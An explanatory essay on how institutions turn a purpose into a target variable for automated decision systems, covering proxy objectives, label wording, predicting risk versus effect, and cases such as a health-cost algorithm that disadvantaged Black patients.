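# Specifying the Question an Automated Decision System Answers, and Testing for Proxy Objectives

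## From a purpose to a question a machine can answer

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or produces scores or recommendations that influence those decisions. Welfare agencies use such systems to determine who qualifies for a benefit, colleges to identify students who may drop out, and hospitals to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. American courts use them before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions with pretrial risk assessment tools.

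An automated decision system cannot act on an instruction like "help the people who need it most". Someone first has to specify which recorded data to use, what quantity to predict or condition to check, and how to act on the result. A computer can answer the question this produces, but that question may differ from the one the institution had in mind.

Governments differ on which software their rules cover. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that produces a score or summary for an officer to read before deciding, as well as hand-written rules that stand in for human judgement. It excludes a check that applicants are 18 where the regulation plainly requires it. California's rules are narrower. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a law firm's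 summary, quotes them as covering technology that uses computation to "replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Under the European Union's AI Act, software that only executes rules written by people is not an "AI system", according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Canadian definition is the useful one here because ten lines of ordinary code can be built around a badly chosen question as easily as a neural network can.

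### What exactly gets automated

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness and machine learning, separates three kinds of automation.

Some systems apply an existing rule and don't learn from data. An agency decides who may have a benefit, programmers turn the policy into code, and the computer applies the code to each claim. These systems are attractive because the same inputs always give the same answer, but any mistake in translating the policy also recurs every time. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, retell a case that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The software correctly added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window that began when the person claimed, but the total could differ from their monthly wage. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and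 29 April could have both payments fall in one window, and the system would then set the benefit as if they earned £2,000 a month.

Other systems copy decisions that people used to make by judgement. For example, a school collects graded essays and trains a model to give new essays the grades that teachers would have given. The model learns to reproduce the teacher's grade, whether or not the teacher was right, and it may use different criteria. The chapter's example is a model that gives higher grades for sophisticated vocabulary. Better writers tend to use more of it, so the model's grades are roughly right even though it doesn't check an essay's logic or facts.

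Other systems predict an outcome, an approach the chapter calls predictive optimization. A college that wants students who will do well academically picks a measurable outcome, such as grade point average, and uses data on past students to determine how much each item in an application counts. A traditional admissions committee debates the criteria and their weights, but a college using this approach has to focus the debate almost entirely on what to predict, because the weights then follow from whatever predicts it best. This forces the college to state its goal, which committees often avoid doing, but it also makes it hard to pursue several goals at once.

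Copying people and predicting outcomes can overlap. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police decide whom to arrest, so a model meant to predict crime partly copies policing. Large language models are also hard to classify. An agency can write its policy into the model's instructions in plain English, which resembles a coded rule, but how the model handles those words depends on its earlier training to predict the next piece of a text.

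### The chain, link by link

An imaginary city has 50,000 older residents on its health register and enough money for nurses to make regular home visits to 500 of them. The city's elected council decided that the visits should go to people likely to fall ill, so that fewer of them do. This is the **purpose**, which is what the institution wants the decision to achieve, stated in ordinary words.

The quality that the purpose refers to is the **construct**, here something like "health need". Jacobs and Wallach contrast height, which a ruler measures with small errors, with socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from income, education, occupation and so on. Health need must also be inferred. It has more than one reasonable meaning, too. For example, a dying patient whom no visit can help could be said to have a great need of visits or none. In the invented city, the programme's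 managers settle the meaning, perhaps without noticing.

The data team now needs a **target variable**, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. It chooses emergency hospital admission within twelve months. Admission is a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of the construct, and it misses residents who fall gravely ill at home and never call an ambulance. The team uses it mostly because the hospital keeps records of it, which makes it a "target of convenience", in the chapter's phrase. Liu and colleagues are more forgiving. They point out that hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing, so an analyst who predicts cost may be using the data the hospital produces, and is not necessarily naive.

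The **label** is the value of the target variable for one past case. A resident whom the hospital admitted as an emergency last year has the label 1, and her neighbour, who stayed well, has the label 0.

**Features** are the recorded information that the system receives about each person, such as age, earlier admissions, number of prescriptions and district. The data team selects them from the city's records, as the law allows. If no database records that a resident's daughter visits every evening, two people who differ only in that respect get the same score.

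The **loss function** is the formula that scores how wrong a prediction is. A data scientist chooses it, usually from a short list of standard formulas. A typical one is squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. If the model gives a resident a 0.8 chance of admission and the hospital does admit her, the loss is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If she stays well, it is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The formula doesn't account for what a missed illness does to the resident or what a wasted visit costs the city unless somebody adds that information.

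Training then consists of many small corrections. The software starts with more or less arbitrary weights on the features, makes a prediction for each of thousands of past residents, compares the predictions with the labels, and averages the losses. It shifts the weights in whatever direction lowers that average, and repeats these steps until the average stops falling. The software has no separate definition of illness, so only the labels and the formula guide the corrections.

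The model's scores are also a kind of average. Suppose 100 past residents have identical features and the hospital admitted 30 of them. The single score with the lowest average squared error for this group is 0.3, which gives an error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a score of 0.5. A well-trained model therefore assigns 0.3 to the next person with those features.

To turn scores into decisions, the city needs a **threshold**, a score above which it acts. With 500 places for 50,000 people, the budget determines the threshold, which falls at the 500th-highest score. If the council doubled the budget, the threshold would drop, although nobody's health would have changed. Other institutions set the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed cases. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, X is a person's features, Y is the outcome, and R(X) = E[Y | X] is the average outcome expected for people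 with those features. The rule is to act whenever R(X) is greater than the threshold t.

The last step in the chain is the **action**, the nurse's visit. No earlier step includes it, because the features, labels and loss function describe who fell ill but not what a nurse can do about it.

European law already distinguishes an AI system's objectives from its intended purpose. A recital to the AI Act states that the two may differ. The European Commission describes objectives as internal to the system, such as optimising a cost function, and the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind for it.

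### Three questions, three lists

The city's analysts could take "people likely to fall ill" to mean at least three different quantities. The figures below are invented, and each group has 500 members, so the city can visit exactly one group.

| Group | Chance of emergency admission without visits | Chance with visits | Cost of care next year, per person | People whom visiting the whole group keeps out of hospital |
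|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail people near the end of a long illness | 80% | 78% | $15,000 | 10 |
| People in stable health on a very expensive drug | 10% | 9% | $40,000 | 5 |
| People living alone who muddle their medicines | 40% | 20% | $5,000 | 100 |

The number of people the city keeps out of hospital depends on which question its model answers, even if the model answers it perfectly. If the model predicts who will be ill, it selects the frail group, and the city keeps 10 people out of hospital. If it predicts who will cost most, it selects the people on the expensive drug, and the number is 5. If it predicts who would gain most from a visit, it selects the people who mix up their medicines, and the number is 100.

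The substitution is easy to make in small steps that look sensible. Jacobs and Wallach describe American care programmes that aimed to select the patients who would benefit most, assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and then in many cases measured need by the cost of care.

The example uses invented numbers, so it shows only that the lists can differ. If visits helped the sickest people most, ranking by sickness would work just as well. Whether it does depends on how risk and gain are related in a given programme. Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for a person's outcome without the intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Ranking by risk means ranking by E[Y(0) | X], while ranking by gain means ranking by the expected difference, which for a bad outcome like illness is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

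The difference a visit makes is much harder to learn. The city either visits a resident or doesn't, so it never sees both outcomes for the same person, and its past records contain no label for this gain. To estimate it, the city would have to visit some people at random and compare them with the rest, or assume that the people it visited in the past were otherwise like the unvisited people with the same recorded features.

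A prediction is sometimes enough to make a decision. In a parable that Liu and colleagues borrow, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because she knows what an umbrella does and carrying one does not affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs more than a forecast, because how the patient would fare untreated does not settle whether the drug would help. Deciding whether a nurse should visit a patient is probably more like deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

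Limited evidence suggests that the people at highest risk are not always those who would gain most from help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment with over 53,000 college students, testing nudges to renew financial-aid applications before a non-binding deadline. In one year, nudging everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Students in the middle of the range of likelihood to file responded best, and nudging only those least likely to file, the obvious way to save effort, turned out to be a bad policy. The researchers estimate that nudging half the students under their preferred policy would keep around 75% of the benefit. This is a single, light intervention, so nobody should apply the pattern to home visits without checking that it holds there.

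Health programmes have had the same problem. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* notes that case managers often pick patients by their risk of bad outcomes such as hospital admission, and contrasts this with "impactability modeling", which predicts who is likely to benefit from a particular programme. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe how an organisation in North Carolina made the switch. Its analysts took 23,455 past patients and used a control population of 14,839 to estimate each patient's expected spending. The difference between actual and expected spending became the new target variable. This target is much closer to measuring benefit, but it measures benefit in dollars. A city that copied the method would find the residents for whom visits save the most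 money, who may not be the residents whose health improves most.

There is still a reasonable case for ranking by risk. Liu and colleagues grant that putting the worst-off first fits common ideas of who deserves help, and baseline risk is far easier to estimate. Many people would defend sending the nurses to the frail group because its members are dying. But the purpose would then be care or comfort, with prevention a minor part, and the council should say so before anyone trains a model.

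### Two separate failures

A system can fail the city by answering the wrong question, such as predicting cost when the council cared about preventable illness. More accuracy does not fix this. Liu and colleagues discuss an American scheme that scores people on unemployment benefit by how long they are likely to stay on it, and sends those with high scores to compulsory employment and training services. In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues predicted this duration better than earlier models in other states had, but found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

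The system can also answer the right question but get it badly wrong in an unusual case. Suppose the city correctly trains its model to predict who gains from a visit. One resident has diabetes, a tidy record and no hospital admissions. His wife gave him his insulin every day, and she died last week. The register has no field for that, so he scores low. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this a broken-leg case, meaning one with a rare and decisive fact that the statistical rule does not take into account. Choosing a better target variable would not help this man, and one mistake among 50,000 residents would barely change the model's average accuracy.

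## How the question is chosen and written down

In the invented city, the council states a purpose, the managers decide what it means, and the data team picks something to predict. Real projects are rarely this orderly. People change the question partway through because the data they hoped for doesn't exist, and they don't always check whether the new question still serves the purpose.

### From good leads to a credit score

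*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes this process in a project at a subsidiary of a large American e-commerce company. One of the two researchers observed it while working at the parent company as a data scientist for six months in 2017. The subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or little credit history, and sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

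The project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what quality was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers have different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

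The question was sensible, but CarCorp couldn't answer it. The company had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists asked the business team to collect better records. Meanwhile, both teams looked for data they already had that they could use instead.

Credit scores matter a great deal to dealers, but American law barred CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, so it had only approximate ranges, for about 10% of its leads. The new plan was to predict the range for everyone else, but the ranges did not line up, since one supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people who scored above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the business analysts proposed predicting only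 whether a person's score was above 500.

The team was now using dealer approval as a stand-in for lead quality, and a credit score above 500 as a stand-in for dealer approval. Many people scored between 476 and 525, and the best models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of them were above 500. Adding free tax data by postcode did not help. The team decided against buying a commercial dataset because it could not test the data's value without paying first, and the company halted the project two months later. A business analyst explained the failure by saying that there are a thousand reasons for bad credit, most of which no database captures. As Passi and Barocas point out, he was by then judging the project by whether it could predict the score. His explanation no longer mentioned the original aim of sending dealers better leads.

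The change of target would also have changed who got a loan. Matching gave nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas under the cut-off a person with a score of 490 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed such people before. However, a matching model learns from the dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, and the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas don't say which version was better, but they report that the staff chose on the basis of data, cost and feasibility, and never explicitly debated the ethics of either. This was a single project that never launched, although they saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

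The purpose can be bad even when the target is feasible and accurate and the model predicts it well. Some American colleges predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a 2005 magazine article that explains the appeal: a college can split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship among four wealthier applicants, who then pay the rest of their tuition, and gain $240,000 over four years.

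### What data scientists trade away

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen their targets. ("Bricolage" means making things from whatever is available.) The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until they found it acceptable, whereas most textbooks on measurement tell the analyst to define the construct first and then collect data to fit.

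The interviewees weighed five criteria. **Validity** is whether the target captures the construct, and **predictability** is whether a model can forecast it accurately. **Simplicity** matters because someone has to explain and maintain the system. The head of a data science team at an education company considered an essay-scoring model with several targets, which was expected to improve validity, but dropped it because the extra parts made the code less reliable. **Portability** is whether the target can be used in other places. One interviewee settled for coarse information on animals' health so that the model could run in different veterinary clinics. **Resources** include other people's time. A data scientist at a maths tutoring company could have checked his target better by testing pupils more often, but thought this would take time from an already crowded school year.

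These compromises are individually reasonable, but the interviewees held some criteria more firmly than others. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance. One would not proceed with an AUC below 0.7. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given a random person who had the outcome and a random person who did not, the model scores the first higher 70% of the time. The interviewees were more flexible about validity, and adjusted their standard to how much they thought was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance is measured by a single number, whereas assessing validity takes several kinds of evidence and some judgement.

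When a target failed, the data scientists had a few standard repairs, one of which was to replace it with another target. An interviewee who wanted to predict complications of diabetes found heart problems too hard to forecast and switched to kidney function. The features included kidney measurements closely related to the new target's definition, so the model's success may have been partly circular. The interviewee accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but said a clinic would need a higher standard.

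Another repair was to combine several records into one target. To measure "academic work ethic", an interviewee predicted students' grades from their test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor effort. A long illness or a night job could also lower a student's grades. Still, the interviewee had some evidence for the measure. Students who scored low on it were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions fitted later graduation records.

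Borrowing a formula from earlier work also carried risks. The essay-scoring team adopted the field's usual measure of accuracy and got a model that was accurate on average but almost never gave the top mark of six. The team changed the measure after some pupils submitted the same essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score.

Only one of the fifteen interviewees described abandoning a project because the question could not be fixed. The model was supposed to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill to them, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. Statisticians call this problem **selective labels**, when the data contain outcomes only for cases selected by an earlier decision. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem, which the interviewee found by asking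 how the patients had come to be in the dataset.

A sample of fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't show how common these habits are, but published work shows some of the same behaviour. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers on clinical tools that read the free text in health records, and compared each tool's stated clinical goal with what its model learned to predict. Where the two did not match, the developers had chosen the target to suit the available dataset. They then cited other goals as reasons to carry on, and imprecise wording made the limitation hard to see. Hospital staff reading such a paper could easily believe that the tool achieves its stated goal.

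### Software that recommends a target

Testing a target used to take days of work, so a team might try two or three. Software can now train a model for each candidate target in moments. This could help people find better questions or just the targets that are easiest to predict.

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested this on 48 participants from science and technology courses, all with some training in machine learning. Participants chose a target for a model that would identify students whose mental health, or whose academic performance, had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each topic, they could use one of ten yes-or-no outcomes from a survey or join two with "or", as in "feel worried about mental health OR feel angry while attending classes". This gave 55 possible targets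 per topic: 10 single outcomes and 45 pairs.

The software measured each target in two ways. Performance was the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it caught. Relevance was an estimate from a language model of how close the target's description was in meaning to the goal. Each participant did two tasks, with a different version of the software for each:

- The baseline version recommended nothing, but trained a model for any target the participant built.
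- "Relevance First" ranked the targets by relevance.
- "Performance First" ranked them by sensitivity.
- "Pareto Front" put at the top those targets that no other target beat on one measure without losing on the other.

Participants who used the baseline or Performance First chose targets with higher sensitivity and lower relevance than those who used Relevance First or Pareto Front. The differences were large, with the average relevance of final choices more than one standard deviation lower. With the baseline, people typically began with relevant targets and drifted towards ones that scored better, which Guo and colleagues call "performance bias". Participants did not seem to notice it, since those in every condition rated their final choice as moderately relevant. Pareto Front users also finished sooner, in 286 seconds compared with 402 for the baseline, though this difference could well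 be due to chance.

One concern is circularity, because people who could see a relevance score ended up with targets that did well on that score. The researchers therefore built a second measure from the participants' own judgements of which targets were more relevant, and found the same pattern. The lack of a slow-feedback comparison seems a more serious weakness. The researchers attribute the drift to fast feedback, but every version of the software gave fast feedback. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people neglect relevance less when they can see a number for it.

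Students with fifteen minutes and no stake in the result may also behave differently from a hospital's analysts. Closeness of meaning is a crude test of a target, because a target can sound exactly right and still leave out half the people it should count.

### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

Sometimes there is no suitable record, and an institution pays people to label cases by hand. The wording of their task then becomes part of the question the system answers.

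Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar. It could ask people whether each meal is high in sugar and let a computer apply the ban, or it could show them the rule and ask whether each meal breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people answer these two questions differently, even though logically the answers should be the same.

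The researchers made up four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each set prohibited three features. For each set they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 online workers judged every item under each form of the task. Workers in the descriptive condition said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Workers in the normative condition read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

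The descriptive condition produced more violations in all four settings. The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between conditions by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, rising to 63% of the meals on which the descriptive workers disagreed.

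For 11 of the 12 features taken separately, workers in the descriptive condition were also more likely to say that the feature was present. The gap therefore did not arise only because a single "yes" out of three makes a violation, which lets a few careless answers add up. A significant gap also remained when the researchers told a further group of descriptive workers what the question was for, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, so missing context did not fully explain it.

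Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could hurt someone. A worker who wrongly reports a violation accuses somebody, whereas a mistake about sugar only misdescribes a meal. If their suggestion is right, workers who judge violations are already weighing the harms of different errors, unlike workers who list features.

The team trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would if 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or 50% to 95% of the data were thrown away.

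This doesn't show that the verdicts were correct and the descriptive labels wrong. A school that wants its sugar rule applied strictly might prefer the descriptive labels, and the researchers leave open which way of judging is better. They recommend that anyone who supplies labelled data publish the exact wording that the labellers saw. Buyers could then tell which question the labellers answered. The wording also matters when an agency writes instructions for a language model, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did for reviewing contracts, although this experiment tested no such system.

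In the home-visit programme, "Does this record mention confusion about medicines?" and "Should a nurse visit this person?" are different tasks for a labeller. The city would need to choose one before paying for 10,000 answers.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of acting

Even with perfect labels for emergency admission, the city would learn only who is likely to be admitted. Ranking people by risk can still be right, and simple algebra shows when.

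Let E[Y(0) | X] be a person's risk without visits, and suppose that visits remove a share k of it. The gain from visiting is then k × E[Y(0) | X]. If k is the same for everyone, the people at highest risk gain most, and the city needs only a prediction. An umbrella, for example, keeps off nearly all the rain whoever holds it. In the invented city, however, k is 2.5% for the frail group, 10% for the people on the expensive drug and 50% for those who muddle their medicines.

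Past action can also distort the prediction itself. A model trained on ordinary records learns E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever the institution was doing at the time. Suppose the city had run a pilot in which nurses visited everyone who muddles their medicines. Admissions in that group would have fallen from 40% to 20%, and a model trained on that year would rate these people as half as risky as they are without help. The city might then respond to the lower risk scores by stopping the visits that had lowered them. Liu and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under a stated action instead, such as the chance of admission if no nurse comes. They also describe the opposite error, "zombie predictions", in which a model trained before a reform keeps overstating risks that the reform has reduced.

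A decision based on a prediction can help cause the predicted outcome. If a lender charges a borrower more because a model predicts default, the higher payments make default more likely, and a default then makes the forecast look accurate.

The obvious remedy is to predict the effect of acting, but measuring effects takes far more data than measuring risks. Suppose the city took 200 people who muddle their medicines, visited a randomly chosen 100, and compared the two groups' admission rates. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 6 percentage points, so a true effect of 20 points would stand out. The effect on frail people is only 2 points, which is too small for a comparison of that size to detect reliably. To measure it with the same precision relative to its size, the city would need about 8,300 frail people in each group, and it has 500 in total. This shortage matters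 less than it might seem, because the city mainly needs to learn that the effect is small.

If the city won't draw lots, it must make assumptions about its old records. Nurses must have visited some people of each kind and left others unvisited, or there is nothing to compare. The records must also contain whatever the nurses used to decide whom to visit. If they picked people who sounded confused on the telephone, and nobody wrote that down, the visited residents were worse off from the start and the visits will look less useful than they were.

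### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to institutions using predictive optimization to make decisions about individuals. They consider it illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show how a particular system avoids the usual flaws of this approach.

They name seven flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the outcome a system predicts may not match the concept it is meant to measure. The people a system scores often differ from the people in its training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a score that is equally well calibrated for both groups generally can't also have the same false-alarm rate for both. A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was meant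 to save. People also change their behaviour to get a better score.

None of these objections is new on its own. The paper argues that they occur together, and that redesign can't remove them without also removing what made the approach attractive. The researchers collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight that were widespread and consequential. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. However, some of the partial evidence reflects the developers' secrecy, and eight prominent systems are not a random sample.

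One reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, who came up with the umbrella comparison, argue that such problems are common, and their main example is whether to replace a patient's hip or knee. A forecast of death can plausibly help, since an operation with a long recovery does little for someone with months to live. But it doesn't identify which of the remaining patients would benefit most. Wang and colleagues say they found no problem for which a prediction was enough to identify the best intervention. This seems too strong as a guide to practice, because a decision can be good without being the best available. Liu and colleagues argue more moderately that a prediction is enough if the institution already knows enough about the benefits and drawbacks of each action.

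Another reply is that the alternatives are bad too. Wang and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang's argument that, under ordinary bureaucratic rules, officials choose categories that feel relevant, interest groups lobby to add their own, and hardly anyone tests whether the result serves its goal. Human judgement is costly, inconsistent and often biased. American cities adopted a vulnerability score to allocate scarce housing, and Liu and colleagues note that without one they might have relied on luck or on who applied first. But the score missed some people's needs, and its developer eventually said cities should phase it out.

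Wang and colleagues answer that nobody has to choose between machine learning and a crude rule, because a short formula that a clerk can work out by hand is often about as accurate as a machine learning model. They cite a study in which a model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. This is a good argument against complexity but a weaker one against prediction, because a two-feature formula still predicts rearrest, with whatever flaws rearrest has as a measure of crime.

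Results from real programmes are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts seems to have had little or no effect. The Georgia trial tested predictions and advisers together, so the advisers may explain most of the gain.

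It seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a system, since they hold the data and chose the target. But an institution that keeps its old rule should have to justify it too. A city that assigns visits first-come, first-served has also chosen whom to help, and can be asked what that achieves.

### A written specification

Most of the mistakes above would be easier to catch if someone had written the question down before building the system. A statement of intended purpose, which some laws require, leaves too much open. Even "student dropout" is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues list the targets that different colleges have used to predict dropout with a single product, Navigate, including enrolment until the next autumn, graduation within four years and graduation at any time. A student who takes a year off and then graduates counts as a dropout under some of these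 targets but not others.

Here is a specification for the home-visit programme. The entries and figures are invented, and another city could reasonably fill it in differently.

| Item | What to settle | Entry for the home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the decision should achieve, in ordinary words | Fewer older residents fall seriously ill. Comfort for dying people is the job of a separate programme. |
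| Population | Whom the system may rank, and who is missing from the records | Everyone on the health register who lives at home. Outreach staff look for older residents who never registered. |
| Moment of decision | When the decision falls, and what the city knows by then | 1 October each year, using only what the records held on that date. News of a sudden change leads to a fresh decision within three days. |
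| Construct | The quality that matters | How far a year of visits would lower this person's chance of serious illness. |
| Target and time horizon | The recorded quantity, and over what period | The reduction that visits make in the chance of an emergency admission, or a death outside hospital, within twelve months. To measure it, the city gives out half of the first year's places by lot. |
| Action | What happens to the people selected | A nurse visits every two weeks for a year and checks medicines, food and the risk of falls. |
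| Costs of each error | What a wasted visit and a missed case cost, and who says so | A year of visits costs $2,000 per person. The council values each emergency avoided at $20,000, including the suffering. If more than 500 people qualify, those who would gain most come first. |
| Information to be considered | What must reach the decision, including facts that no database holds | Age, past admissions, prescriptions, who helps the person each day, and notes from nurses and relatives. Staff telephone if the entry on daily help is blank. |
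| Cases excluded | Whom the system must not decide about | Anyone who has just lost a carer or left hospital. A nurse decides these cases directly. |
| Who may change it | Who controls each entry | The council controls the purpose, construct, target and costs. The programme manager controls the rest. The data team may change the model but none of these entries. Every change carries a date and a reason. |

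At these costs, a year of visits is worth paying for only if it reduces risk by more than 10 percentage points, because the reduction times $20,000 must exceed $2,000. Of the three groups in the earlier example, only the people who muddle their medicines qualify. The frail group, with a reduction of 2 points, gets nothing from this programme. Some councillors will strongly object to that. They can publicly change the programme's purpose or the value they put on an avoided emergency, which is much better than an analyst quietly adjusting the model to make the list look kinder.

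The lottery will also be unpopular. Most residents will go without visits whatever the city does, but under a lottery nurses will sometimes visit a person who seems to need it less than a neighbour who goes without. The council has to decide whether learning whom the visits help justifies running the lottery for a year.

The diabetic man whose late wife used to give him his insulin would go straight to a nurse under this specification, but only if someone tells the city that she has died.

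## How a proxy comes to differ from the purpose

The city's specification still uses countable outcomes, emergency admissions and deaths outside hospital, to stand in for serious illness, and they won't match it for every resident. Some mismatches are random and tend to cancel out, but most of the harm comes from those that affect the same people year after year.

### The proxy as the construct plus an error

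Write Y* for the construct, such as a resident's true need, and Y for the proxy in the city's records. For any person,

Y = Y* + e

where e is the error, the amount by which the record overstates or understates the need. This treats need as a number on the same scale as the record, which is a simplification.

Suppose Ada's need is 60 and Ben's is 50, so Ada should come first. If the error is pure luck, each record might be 15 points too high or 15 too low with equal probability. Ada's record is then 75 or 45, and Ben's is 65 or 35. Ben ranks ahead in one of the four combinations, when Ada's record is too low and his is too high, so the city gets the order right three times in four. It can do better by averaging several years of records, because good and bad luck cancel.

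Now suppose that Ada also lives an hour from the hospital and uses it less than her health warrants, so her record is a further 20 points too low every year. It is now 55 or 25, and Ben ranks above her in three of the four combinations. Averaging more years reduces the random error but not this systematic one. Ada's average settles at 40 and Ben's at 50, so with enough data the city will wrongly put Ben first almost every time.

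On average, two people swap places in the ranking when their systematic errors differ by more than their needs do. If everyone's record understated their need by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, but a rule such as "visit everyone above 50" would miss people.

Training a model doesn't remove systematic error. A model that minimises squared error learns the average label of people with the same features, which is

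E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X].

If the errors are random, the last term is zero, and the city needs only enough data for them to average out. But if a feature such as district predicts who lives far from the hospital, the last term is not zero, and the model learns the shortfall just as it learns the illness. An ordinary accuracy check won't reveal this because it compares the predictions with the same faulty labels.

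### Five sources of error

Two years before the interviews with data scientists described earlier, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set out where such errors come from. They drew a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. Recorded features influence past decisions, and so do facts that the model never receives, such as what a caller told a social worker. In many settings, those decisions then influence both the construct and the proxy. The paper calls the resulting errors "target variable bias" and names five sources:

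- **Outcome measurement error:** the record differs systematically from the construct. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data show whom the police arrested again.
- **Intervention effects:** past decisions changed the outcome. A tutor helps a struggling pupil to pass, and the data make pupils like her look safe without a tutor.
- **Selective labels:** the outcome exists only for people who received one of the possible decisions. A court can't observe whether a defendant would have missed the trial if a judge kept him in jail.
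- **Selection bias:** earlier decision makers favoured some kinds of people, so the data contain too many of them and too few of others. If judges seldom released people from one group, a model has few outcomes from which to learn about that group.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A social worker investigates a family because of what she heard on the telephone, and the same facts affect what happens to the child.

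Measurement error can occur anywhere, but the other four can occur only when the decision affects the outcome. If a person and a model estimate the calories in a photographed meal, their estimates don't change the meal. Guerdan and colleagues point out that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use tasks like this, although real agencies mostly use predictions to decide whom to help, release or lend to.

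The diagram also helps identify which missing outcome a system needs to estimate. For a programme that offers help, like the home visits, the system must estimate what would happen to each person without it, whereas for a bank or a bail court it must estimate the risk if the applicant gets the loan or the defendant goes free.

Much research doesn't examine whether the proxy matches the construct. The paper lists five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that assume the two are identical. The framework doesn't estimate the size of any of the errors, and the health-cost study is much more informative about that.

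### When cost stood in for health

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so the systems use software to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring roughly 200 million Americans a year at the time. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial product works, but this team had the tool's inputs, its scores and the quantity its makers had trained it to predict.

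The team studied 49,618 insured primary care patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

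When the researchers compared medical costs instead, the gap nearly disappeared. At the median score, Black patients had medical costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software was predicting cost, and its predictions were about equally good for both groups.

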